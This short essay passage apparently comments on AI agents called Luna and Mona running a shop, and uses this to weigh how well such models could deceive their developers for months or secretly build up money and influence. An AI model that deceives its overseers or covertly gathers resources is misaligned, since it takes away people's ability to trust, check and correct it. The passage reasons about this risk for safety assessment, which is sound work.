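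Other dangers have more in common with running a shop. An AI that wanted to deceive its developers for months, or to secretly build up money and influence, would have to keep its story consistent while alert people tried to catch it. Luna and Mona would probably be bad at that, which is mildly reassuring about models like theirs. That reassurance would weaken if an agent ran a shop for three months without rescue, despite determined attempts to cheat it.
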